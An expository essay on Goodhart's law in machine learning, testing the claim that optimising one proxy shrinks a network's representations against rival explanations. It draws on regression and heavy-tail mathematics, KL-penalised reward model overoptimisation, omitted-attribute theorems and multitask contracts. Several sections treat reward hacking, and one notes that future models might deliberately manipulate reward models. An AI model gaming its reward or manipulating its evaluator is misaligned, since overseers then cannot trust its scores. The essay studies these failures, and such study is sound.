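# Goodhart's law and the loss of representational dimensions when a system is optimised for one metric

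## The claim, its terms and its parts

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a poorer guide once people or machines start to optimise it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England, stated it in 1975 as a remark about monetary policy. Writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals, research funding and artificial intelligence. It applies directly to machine learning because training a neural network means adjusting it until some number improves.

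A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of that input. One explanation of why Goodhart's law might hold for networks trained on a single metric is that the training makes the representation drop content the metric does not reward. Abilities that depended on that content then get worse even as the score rises. No single paper appears to state the whole explanation. Its parts come from work on proxy measures in economics and statistics, from the theory of how networks learn, and from experiments on image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models.

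### What collapsed in 1975

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to hold down inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to steer the money supply instead. Each country tended to target whichever measure of money had so far kept the steadiest relation to incomes, and hence to inflation. Britain changed its system of monetary control in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the old relations had broken down, and the measures chosen as targets seemed to be the worst affected. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In an encyclopedia entry that a blog later reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway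 line" and said that it rested on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

The regularity can be genuine. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government which notices that sales of wedding rings predict births about a year later. The two are correlated because people buy rings before they marry, and many then have children. But if the government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, couples will marry without rings or have children without marrying, and ring sales will no longer predict births well.

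The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came two decades after Goodhart's own. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about the audit of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the examination, where the more everyone expects a good result, the less the result distinguishes one student from another.

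Both writers, then, describe the breakdown of a statistical relation between two quantities. Later work on AI has mostly kept that meaning. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, tracks this relation during training with a rolling correlation between the reward the model receives and the true reward. The correlation stays near 1 while the reward is sound and drifts towards 0 or below when it is not. Computing it requires only the two series of scores, not the network's activations. Researchers who study representations also use the word "collapse", but they mean that a network's activations have come to occupy fewer dimensions, and Goodhart's sentence is not evidence for that kind of collapse.

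### Goal, proxy, representation and direction

The *goal* is what the designer wants. It usually depends on many features, and nobody can measure it fully. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the designer optimises instead, such as a loss, a reward or a test score. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives the example of software that at least 22 American states were using to mark school essays. The goal is to recognise good writing, and the proxy is a score based mainly on sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement. The score may well track quality among essays that students write in the ordinary way, but it fails badly under optimisation pressure, because randomly generated gibberish scores well if it contains enough sophisticated words.

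A *Goodhart failure* is a case in which pushing the proxy further stops improving the goal or makes it worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses "strong" only for the harmful version, where proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard someone pursues the proxy. A program that generates a million drafts and submits the highest-scoring one applies far more of it than a student who writes two drafts and submits the higher-scoring one.

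Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to tell cats from dogs in photographs. For each photograph, some layer of the network computes 512 activations, and this vector *h* is the *representation* of the photograph. A *direction* is a line through the 512-dimensional space, given by a unit vector *w*, and the value of a photograph along it is the dot product *w·h*. The values along one direction might separate cats from dogs, while those along another might separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones. The proxy is the training loss, which penalises only mistakes about the species. If setting and species are unrelated in the training photographs, the indoor–outdoor direction is an *unmeasured direction*, one whose content does not affect the proxy. If most of the cats are lying on sofas, however, the setting helps to predict the species and the direction is no longer unmeasured. Whether a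 direction is unmeasured therefore depends on the data as well as the labels.

*Dimension loss* is the shrinking or erasure of directions during training. In the example, indoor and outdoor photographs would drift towards the same value along *w* until nothing downstream could tell them apart. Researchers look for this with measures such as effective rank, which counts the dimensions a representation uses, and with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on frozen activations to test whether a property can still be read from them.

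In language models the proxy takes several forms. Developers first train a model to predict text, and all later training is called *post-training*. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce example answers, so the proxy is the probability it assigns to them. A *reward model* is a separate network that learns from human judgements to score answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise that score. *Preference optimisation*, best known in the form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The measure is the target by definition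 in all these methods, as Thomas and Uminsky observe of deep learning in general.

### Three places where dimensions can go missing

"Losing dimensions" to a metric can refer to the metric, the world or the model, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

Summarising a many-sided goal in one number leaves parts of it out, even before a system is optimised for that number. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Several of the strongest predictors made no medical sense, among them accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, been tested and received the billing code for a stroke, which is different from who had suffered one. The target missed that difference before training began, so the model largely picked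 out people who use a lot of health care.

Theorists can treat this kind of loss as a shortage of information. In the formal model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits about the true reward. The paper also proves that if designers constrain the agent's capabilities enough, some proxy will improve on the status quo. Both results depend on the proxy and the agent's capabilities, with no assumption about how the agent represents its inputs.

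Loss in the world happens when people or machines run down whatever the metric omits. In the 2000s, England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals responded by cancelling scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency department, keeping patients in queues of ambulances, and counting stretchers in hallways as beds. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but the figure in a survey of patients was 69%. Hospitals moved resources and attention, but the surgeons whose operations were cancelled still knew how to operate. A theorem on omitted attributes gives conditions under which optimisation must produce this sort of decline.

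The explanation requires a loss in the model itself. A developer might train a language model to write essays for the marking software and find that the essays become less original as the score rises. Perhaps the model's activations still distinguish a fresh argument from a stock one, and it has merely learned to produce the stock one because it scores higher. Or the activations may no longer carry the distinction. The essays could look identical in both cases, but the remedy would differ. A new instruction or a small change of reward might bring back an ability the model has kept, while an ability whose basis is gone has to be learned again.

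A network that produces a single score need not have a one-dimensional internal representation. A chess program's evaluation of a position is a single number, but a good evaluation depends on material, king safety, pawn structure and much else, all of which the program has to compute. The relevant quantity is the number of features the proxy depends on, however few numbers it consists of. Losing dimensions in the model is also different from failing to learn the objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates the true goal, the learning objective that stands in for it and the system that training produces, and argues that there is a gap at each step. A network could satisfy its objective perfectly and still have discarded dimensions that the goal required.

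### The collapse claim as an argument

Stated with its premises apart, the claim runs as follows.

1. The proxy depends on fewer features than the goal.
2. Training on the proxy shrinks internal directions that do not serve it.
3. Abilities outside the proxy rely on those directions.

Therefore those abilities decline while the score rises.

The premise about features is the mathematical one. If the goal and the proxy are written as functions, anyone can check which features each contains. For example, if the goal is *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the proxy is *x*₁, changing *x*₂ alone never changes the proxy. Nobody can write down the function for a real goal such as good writing, so applying the premise there takes judgement, though the judgement is seldom hard.

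The claim assumes that training shrinks directions that have no effect on the loss, which is an empirical premise. The loss alone would leave such directions unchanged, so something else, such as a penalty on large weights, has to shrink them. Whether this happens, and how far it goes, may differ between a small classifier trained from random weights and a large language model lightly adjusted after months of other training.

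It is also an empirical question whether abilities outside the proxy rely on the directions that shrink. A network may hold the same information in several places, so that losing one of them has little effect. It may also hold information that a probe can detect but the network does not use. A correlation between shrinking directions and failing abilities is therefore suggestive at best. Stronger evidence would come from removing or restoring a direction and testing whether the ability is lost or recovered.

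Even where all three premises hold, losing a dimension counts as a Goodhart failure only if the designer's goal needed the ability that was lost with it. Discarding irrelevant detail is a large part of the purpose of learning. A cat-and-dog classifier that discards the setting of its photographs loses a dimension and the ability to recognise those settings, but its owner may never notice.

Goodhart failures can also happen without any loss of dimensions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with one prompt and three possible answers, where the reward is weighted 60% on true acceptability and 40% on a spurious score.

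| Answer | Probability before optimisation | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimisation, the reward tracks acceptability well, with a correlation of about 0.88, and the average acceptability of an answer is 0.743. An optimiser that always picks the highest reward will choose C, the rare answer, and acceptability drops to 0.4. The example involves no representation that could shrink, and a lookup table with three rows would fail in the same way.

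A proxy's positive correlation with its target in ordinary conditions does not guarantee that maximising the proxy maximises the target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets this out formally and adds that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant list four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects: selection for noise, extreme conditions in which old relations no longer hold, interventions that break a causal link, and other agents with goals of their own. None of these requires a change in any internal representation. For example, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that when a language model's training data include the test questions, its benchmark score comes to measure the optimisation process more than the capability. This can happen to a model whose activations have lost no dimensions. The collapse claim predicts a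 rising score alongside a disappointing result, but so do several rival explanations. Only measurements of the representational directions and of the abilities that depend on them can distinguish it from the others.

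## Selecting on a noisy proxy

The simplest alternatives to the collapse claim work without a neural network. They require only a set of candidates, a goal value for each, a proxy for that value that is sometimes wrong, and someone who picks the candidates with the highest proxy scores.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant call their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a firm hires whoever scores highest on an aptitude test, that person is probably able but was probably also lucky on the day, so they will tend to do worse at work than their score suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable with any inexact measure.

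*Extremal* failure comes from extreme conditions. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Engineers who learned on ordinary days how measured wind relates to damage will then underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

*Causal* failure comes from intervening in a system instead of choosing among its existing states. Scores on two school tests correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills the whole class in test-taking, that common cause changes, and one score will probably predict the other less well.

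*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with different aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The same distinctions apply to the reward models that score a language model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps, which is an extremal failure. The failure is causal if length and quality were correlated only because informative answers tend to be long, so that padding an answer raises the reward without improving the answer. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial failures in their experiments because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a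 reward model deliberately, but they thought later systems might be.

### The regression formula

Regressional failure has a simple formula. Write *G* for a candidate's goal value, *e* for the error and *M* = *G* + *e* for the proxy score. Suppose that *G* and *e* are independent, that both follow normal distributions (bell curves), and that both average zero. Among candidates whose proxy score is *m*, the average goal value is

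*m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*e*)),

where var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts *G* from *M*, which equals the covariance of *G* and *M* divided by the variance of *M*. Because the error is independent of the goal, the covariance is simply var(*G*), and the variance of *M* is the sum of the two variances.

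If goal and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a candidate with a proxy score of 4 has an expected goal value of 2. Goal and error are interchangeable in this case, so each contributes half of the score on average. Expecting a goal value of 4 would be too optimistic, but a candidate with a score of 6 is still a better choice because its expected goal value is 3.

Gao and colleagues derive a version of the formula that allows other averages and in which the error may be small and bounded instead of normal. They point out that, under the formula, the goal would always rise with the proxy if regressional failure were the only kind present. In their experiments, they used a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for the goal, and its score rose and then fell. Either the errors violated the formula's assumptions or another kind of failure was also present. They thought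 extremal failure was mainly responsible.

In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth, a writer on AI alignment, tries to build a model in which optimising a nearly correct proxy gives worse results than not optimising at all, and finds it surprisingly hard. If the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, the candidate with the highest score tends to have a high goal value as well as an error in its favour, so more optimisation still helps on average. Wentworth concludes that there is no Goodhart effect without "much more substantive assumptions", so an explanation of a real decline has to supply them.

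### Why the tail of the error matters

One such assumption concerns the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. To reach a proxy score of 10, a good candidate with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 9, while a poor candidate with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10. Selection therefore favours the good candidate only to the extent that errors of at least 9 are more common than errors of at least 10. The table shows how many times likelier the good candidate is to pass each threshold.

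| Distribution of the error | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with standard deviation 1 | 7.0 | 43 | about 14,800 |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, where the chance of exceeding *x* is *x*^(−2.5) | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

If the error is normally distributed, raising the threshold increases the good candidate's advantage over the other. If the error is exponential, the advantage stays the same. If the error follows a power law, the advantage fades as the threshold rises, because an error large enough to lift one candidate over a high threshold is nearly always large enough to lift the other.

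In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how selecting on a proxy affects the goal, assuming that the goal and the error are independent. They measure optimisation pressure by the fraction of candidates that the optimiser keeps. When goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average goal value of the remaining candidates rises and then levels off. For an error that averages 0.1, their formula gives a plateau of about 0.90. Keeping the top 10% of candidates is enough to reach it, and keeping only the top 0.001% does no better. They call this *weak* Goodhart, because further optimisation no longer helps but does no harm. With a power-law error and the same spread of goal values, the average goal value rises, then drops sharply, and ends up back at 0.5, its value without selection. During the drop, the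 proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the remaining candidates, which is the *strong* form.

For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before any selection. By this rule, keeping less than about the top 14% is risky even with a correlation of 0.99, and choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. How well the rule works depends heavily on how the goal itself varies. If the goal also follows a power law and the error has the thinner tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide under heavy selection. In one case where the error had the thicker tail, the rule would have put the danger point at about one candidate in 256, but the harm appeared only at around one in four million.

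When goal and error are both normal, the goal keeps rising as selection tightens, but the correlation between score and goal among the remaining candidates still shrinks towards zero. These candidates all score just above the threshold, so the small differences between their scores are a poor guide to which is best. The decline is slow: if the error's standard deviation is a fifth of the goal's, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the correlation persists until the optimiser keeps only about one candidate in 270,000. Because the correlation can vanish while the goal steadily improves, its loss is not enough to establish a Goodhart failure.

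### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption, because a reward model may well make larger mistakes about bad answers than about good ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption in two cases.

In one of them, goal and error are jointly normal with covariance *c*, and the goal varies more than the error. For a high threshold *m*, the average goal value above the threshold is approximately

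*m* × (var(*G*) + *c*) / (var(*G*) + var(*e*) + 2*c*).

The goal again rises without limit while its correlation with the proxy goes to zero, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call *benign*. Their condition on the variances makes the numerator positive. The numerator is also the covariance between goal and proxy, so if it were negative, the two would have moved in opposite directions from the start and nobody would have chosen that proxy.

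In the other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, the error follows a power law, and the largest errors occur mostly in candidates with small goal values. As the threshold rises, the average goal value falls to zero, the lowest value possible. An independent error with the same tail would return it only to its ordinary average. A thinner tail speeds up the fall. If the chance of an error above *x* shrinks as 1/*x*², doubling a high threshold cuts the average goal value to about a quarter, and if it shrinks as 1/*x*³, to about an eighth. The error dominates the highest scores because of its tail, but the harm to the goal depends on which candidates have the large errors.

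El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even more extreme example. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, so the proxy looks equally reliable everywhere by those two checks. But the error has a thicker tail for worse candidates, so heavy selection drives the average goal value of the selected candidates towards minus infinity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call a failure "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum. By their definitions, the return to an average of 0.5 under an independent power-law error is a weak failure, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it strong.

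These couplings are mathematical constructions, chosen because they can be solved. A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang is a little closer to practice. A program recommends items on a numerical scale, and a user responds by asking for higher or lower ones. The user's taste drifts towards what the program has already recommended. The goal is the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, and the proxy is a forecast of that satisfaction that underestimates the drift. The program has one adjustable parameter, and across 100,000 settings of it the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score had a goal value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting.

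### A penalty on leaving the starting model

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the new model gives. Developers hope that the reward model's errors stay small as long as the answers resemble those it learned from.

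Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this protection can fail when rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme reward shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Given any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite average, one can find another distribution with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

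The proof moves a small amount of probability, *c*/*t*, onto answers with rewards above *t*. Those answers contribute at least *c* to the average reward, because *c*/*t* × *t* = *c*. The divergence is at most about *c*/*t* × log(1/*p*), where *p* is the starting model's own chance of a reward above *t*. Suppose *p* = 1/*t*³ and *c* = 10. With *t* at 10,000, the new model gets an extreme reward on one answer in a thousand, and the divergence is about 0.02. With *t* at a million, the divergence is about 0.0003. The average reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the tail were exponential, with *p* = *e*^(−*t*), the divergence would be about 10 in both cases and the penalty would work as intended.

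A light-tailed goal can hardly change when the divergence is this small. The resulting model receives an enormous reward, but its answers are no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this lack of improvement "catastrophic Goodhart". Their argument does not assume that the error and the goal are independent. However, they also prove that if the error and the goal are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, developers can raise the goal as far as they like by relaxing the penalty.

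That reassurance depends on the error being independent of the goal, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. The goal follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy's error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for candidates with goal values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. About one candidate in a billion passes a proxy threshold of 6 because its goal value is that high, while roughly one in a thousand passes because it has a goal value between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. A high threshold therefore selects almost only mediocre candidates, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every goal value.

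The theorem about heavy tails proves that bad models with a small penalty exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow in ordinary training. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, and one set was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring sequences found none that would let a model gain much reward with little divergence. A model that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have a divergence of more than 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. If these reward models are typical, heavy tails do not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is dependence between error and goal.

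Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a reward model whose tails they had deliberately made heavy. They raised its scores to powers of up to 10, keeping the sign, which stretches only the extremes and leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Under the usual KL penalty, a stronger reward model's ratings stopped rising steadily with the training reward. The relation was more regular under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which weighs large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. This is good evidence that the tail alone can matter, though the stronger reward model is also only a proxy for human judgement.

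Zhang and colleagues also prove that a Rényi penalty limits how much the average reward can rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They prove a similar limit for *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and submits the one with the highest reward. But both limits apply to the proxy rather than the goal. Best-of-*n* is close to selecting above a threshold, and if the error is independent and has a heavy enough tail, the goal still falls back towards its average without selection as *n* grows.

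Because nobody can measure the tail of an error without measuring the goal, *Take Goodhart Seriously* infers that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. It also treats the harmful regime as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the proxy leaves errors free to grow in so many ways. The first claim follows from the mathematics, but the second is a judgement. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and the few reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed.

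### Failure with every dimension intact

Wentworth suggests that the missing assumption is a trade-off. In an old story, Soviet planners judged a nail factory by the number of nails it made, so it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In Wentworth's version, the value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines raises the number without affecting size or strength, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to install. Changing the mould affects both number and size, so the count can mislead. Even so, a factory that began with an absurdly large mould could shrink it and make more nails of a more useful size.

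The harm starts once the factory can no longer improve one quality without reducing another. Wentworth expects most real systems to be near that point already, because people seldom argue against an improvement with no downside. Making more nails may still help for a while if the factory had been making too few, but eventually the loss of size outweighs the gain in number.

Optimising for a proxy can fail without any loss of representational dimensions. The factory's engineers can still tell a large nail from a small one, and the recommendation program had only one adjustable number to begin with. Best-of-*n* sampling is the clearest case because it never updates the language model, so the weights stay the same from the first draft to the last, and the same text produces the same activations. Yet Gao and colleagues found that the gold score could peak and then decline under best-of-*n*, as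 it could under reinforcement learning.

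## Proxies that leave out part of the goal

The nail factory can make more nails only by making them smaller. Trade-offs like this arise wherever several things people value draw on one limited resource, and they are enough to prove a general theorem about proxies that leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves it for a person who delegates a task to a machine.

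### What happens to an omitted attribute

In the model, a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. The goal depends on all *L* attributes and rises when any one of them rises and the others stay the same. The person cannot describe every attribute to the machine, so the proxy includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The proxy also rises with each attribute it includes.

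Every state requires resources, and the amount rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if that amount stays within a fixed limit. Once the machine reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lower bound. The machine starts from an initial state and moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The goal is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement,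 the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is then 10 but can still rise to 14.1, so the system continues until diversity and well-being are both zero. The total ends at 14.1, lower than at the start.

The theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose instead that some omitted attribute were still above its bound. Lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it. The machine could use those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy does contain, which would raise the proxy. It would therefore not have settled on the original state, because a higher proxy value was possible.

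The proof requires every omitted attribute to use some of the shared resource. If maintaining well-being used none of it, lowering well-being would free none for other uses. The proxy must also have no maximum that the system can reach with the resources available. A hospital that has fully met its waiting-time target, and gains nothing by beating it, has no reason to take money from other services to shorten waits further.

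The philosopher Sven Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof uses no assumption about the goal, so it also covers proxies that share no attribute with the goal. Suppose people care only about *x* but measure *y* because the two usually rise together. If both draw on the same budget, maximising *y* drives *x* to its minimum. Neth offers this as one explanation of why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure, and it requires neither noise nor heavy tails.

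### When the decline harms the goal

Driving omitted attributes to their minimum is not always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state may be as good as any other. Whether the result is harmful depends on what the lost attributes were worth and what the machine gained in exchange.

In Neth's main example, the goal is *x* + *y*, where *x* might be happiness and *y* beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is feasible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a goal value of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is *x* alone, optimisation ends at about (4.25, 0). This lowers the goal value from 6 to 4.25 if the starting state is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the starting state is (2, 2).

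Even from (2, 2), it may be better to stop early. The machine could first raise *x* to 4 without changing *y*, which would bring the goal to 6. From there, each gain in *x* requires a loss in *y* about four times as large, rising to about nineteen times near the end. The last part of the route is a Goodhart failure, although the final state is slightly better than the starting one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which the harm has no limit. For any goal value *u*, take all the states within the cost limit that have a goal value of at least *u*, ignoring the lower bounds. The condition is that this set is *compact* for every *u*, which here means roughly that it does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will then eventually reach a state that exceeds the cost limit or is worse than *u*. They prove that this condition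 holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. For any goal value, however low, optimisation will take the goal at least that low if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

Neth's example meets the condition. However much beauty the machine gives up, happiness cannot rise above about 4.32. If the lower bound on beauty were −10 instead of 0, the goal's value would end at about −5.7, and with a bound of −100 it would end at about −95.7. The cause is diminishing returns, since each further unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the one before.

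The condition fails if increasing the measured attribute always adds at least as much to the goal as the resulting loss of other attributes takes away. Suppose that *x* + *y* can be at most 5, the goal is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of *x* that the machine gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which adds twice as much to the goal. Maximising the proxy therefore also maximises the goal, wherever the lower bounds lie.

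Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if some lower bound is low enough, and actual bounds may not be. His example is compact, yet starting from (2, 2), the goal ends higher than it began because beauty cannot fall below zero.

The compactness requirement is too strong because it excludes every goal that has a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worse than *u*, every feasible state is at least as good as *u*, and the feasible states extend downwards without end. Neth demonstrates this by passing *x* + *y* through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes all numbers into the range between 0 and 1 without changing their order. This changes neither the best state nor the state that the proxy leads to, but compactness no longer holds.

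He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest goal value has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. Optimising the proxy pushes all the omitted attributes to their lower bounds, so it cannot end at one of these states. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Fully optimising the proxy then produces a worse outcome than doing nothing.

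In the example, Minimal Balance holds from any start, because the best state has beauty at 3.32. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but fails from (2, 2), because a state without beauty is worth at most 4.25. Neth measures the damage in two ways, which correspond to these conditions. The proxy loses about 2.4 compared with the best feasible state. Compared with the start, it loses 1.75 from (3, 3) but gains 0.25 from (2, 2). Measuring and maximising the true goal would be better than using the proxy if doing so reduced value by less than 2.4.

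Actual Balance nearly assumes the theorem's conclusion, since the only other step is to show that the attribute reaches its bound. But it replaces a question about optimisation with one that people can often answer. Neth describes a university department that measures its research by counting publications. Its members do not need to predict every way the count will change their work. They can ask whether the department's research would be worse than it is now if its papers had no significance, however many it published.

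Both conditions concern only the end of the process. The theorem gives no rate, so the goal may rise for a long time before it falls, or fall immediately.

### Changing the proxy or halting

If every fixed proxy eventually fails, the person could keep replacing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the amount that a small increase adds to the goal, divided by the amount it adds to the cost. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so this would be a good point to switch the proxy from happiness to beauty. In the general version, the person regularly gives the machine a new proxy made of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds all the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best feasible state, assuming compactness and some further conditions on the shapes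 of the goal and cost functions.

Neth doubts that anyone could carry out this method of changing the proxy over time. Since different attributes enter the proxy at different times, the person must be able to measure all of them, but people use proxies because they can't measure every attribute. Calculating sensitivities also requires measuring the goal itself, and the machine must hold constant attributes that may be impossible to observe. Neth still accepts the broader lesson that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

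Neth also considers a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". People optimise the best proxy they have, stop when the goal starts to fall, and look for a better proxy before continuing. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. The strategy might never reach the best state, and even the first step could do harm, but it prevents a long decline. Neth finds it plausible for public policy and AI, provided the AI system lets people switch it off.

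Knowing when to stop optimising may still be difficult, because the effects can arrive late and performance on the goal can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine may sacrifice any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Their guarantees for changing proxies assume a machine that wastes nothing or leaves omitted attributes alone.

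### Workers with several tasks

Economists met the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills that tests cover, and preferred a fixed wage.

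Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a case in which a fixed wage with no bonus is best. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner unless the contractor takes some care over it. Speed and care are equally tiring to work on, and the contractor is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. If the contract pays any bonus for finishing on time, however small, an hour spent on speed always earns more than an hour spent on care. The contractor therefore spends no time on care, and the job is worthless. Under a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the hours as the homeowner wishes.

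As in the theorem about omitted attributes, the unmeasured task ends at its minimum because it competes with the measured one for the same resource. Without that competition, leaving a task out of the measure would not cause neglect. If the tasks instead supported each other, for example because teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula would favour a larger reward for test scores.

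The evidence from real firms is indirect. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Anderson and Schmittlein on the electronics industry, where firms use either their own sales staff or independent representatives. The best predictor of whether a firm used its own staff was how hard it was to measure what each salesperson sold. This fits the model, in which employees have weaker incentives than independent contractors and so are less likely to neglect what nobody measures, such as customers' goodwill. But it does not directly show salespeople neglecting unmeasured work.

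In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI systems. The quality of an answer has several dimensions, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system divides a limited budget, such as computation, among all the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. It is guided partly by the reward and partly by the designer's goal, which it has absorbed to some degree. Wang and Huang prove that a dimension the evaluation leaves out never gets more than its ideal share of the budget, and that the overall result falls short of the ideal.

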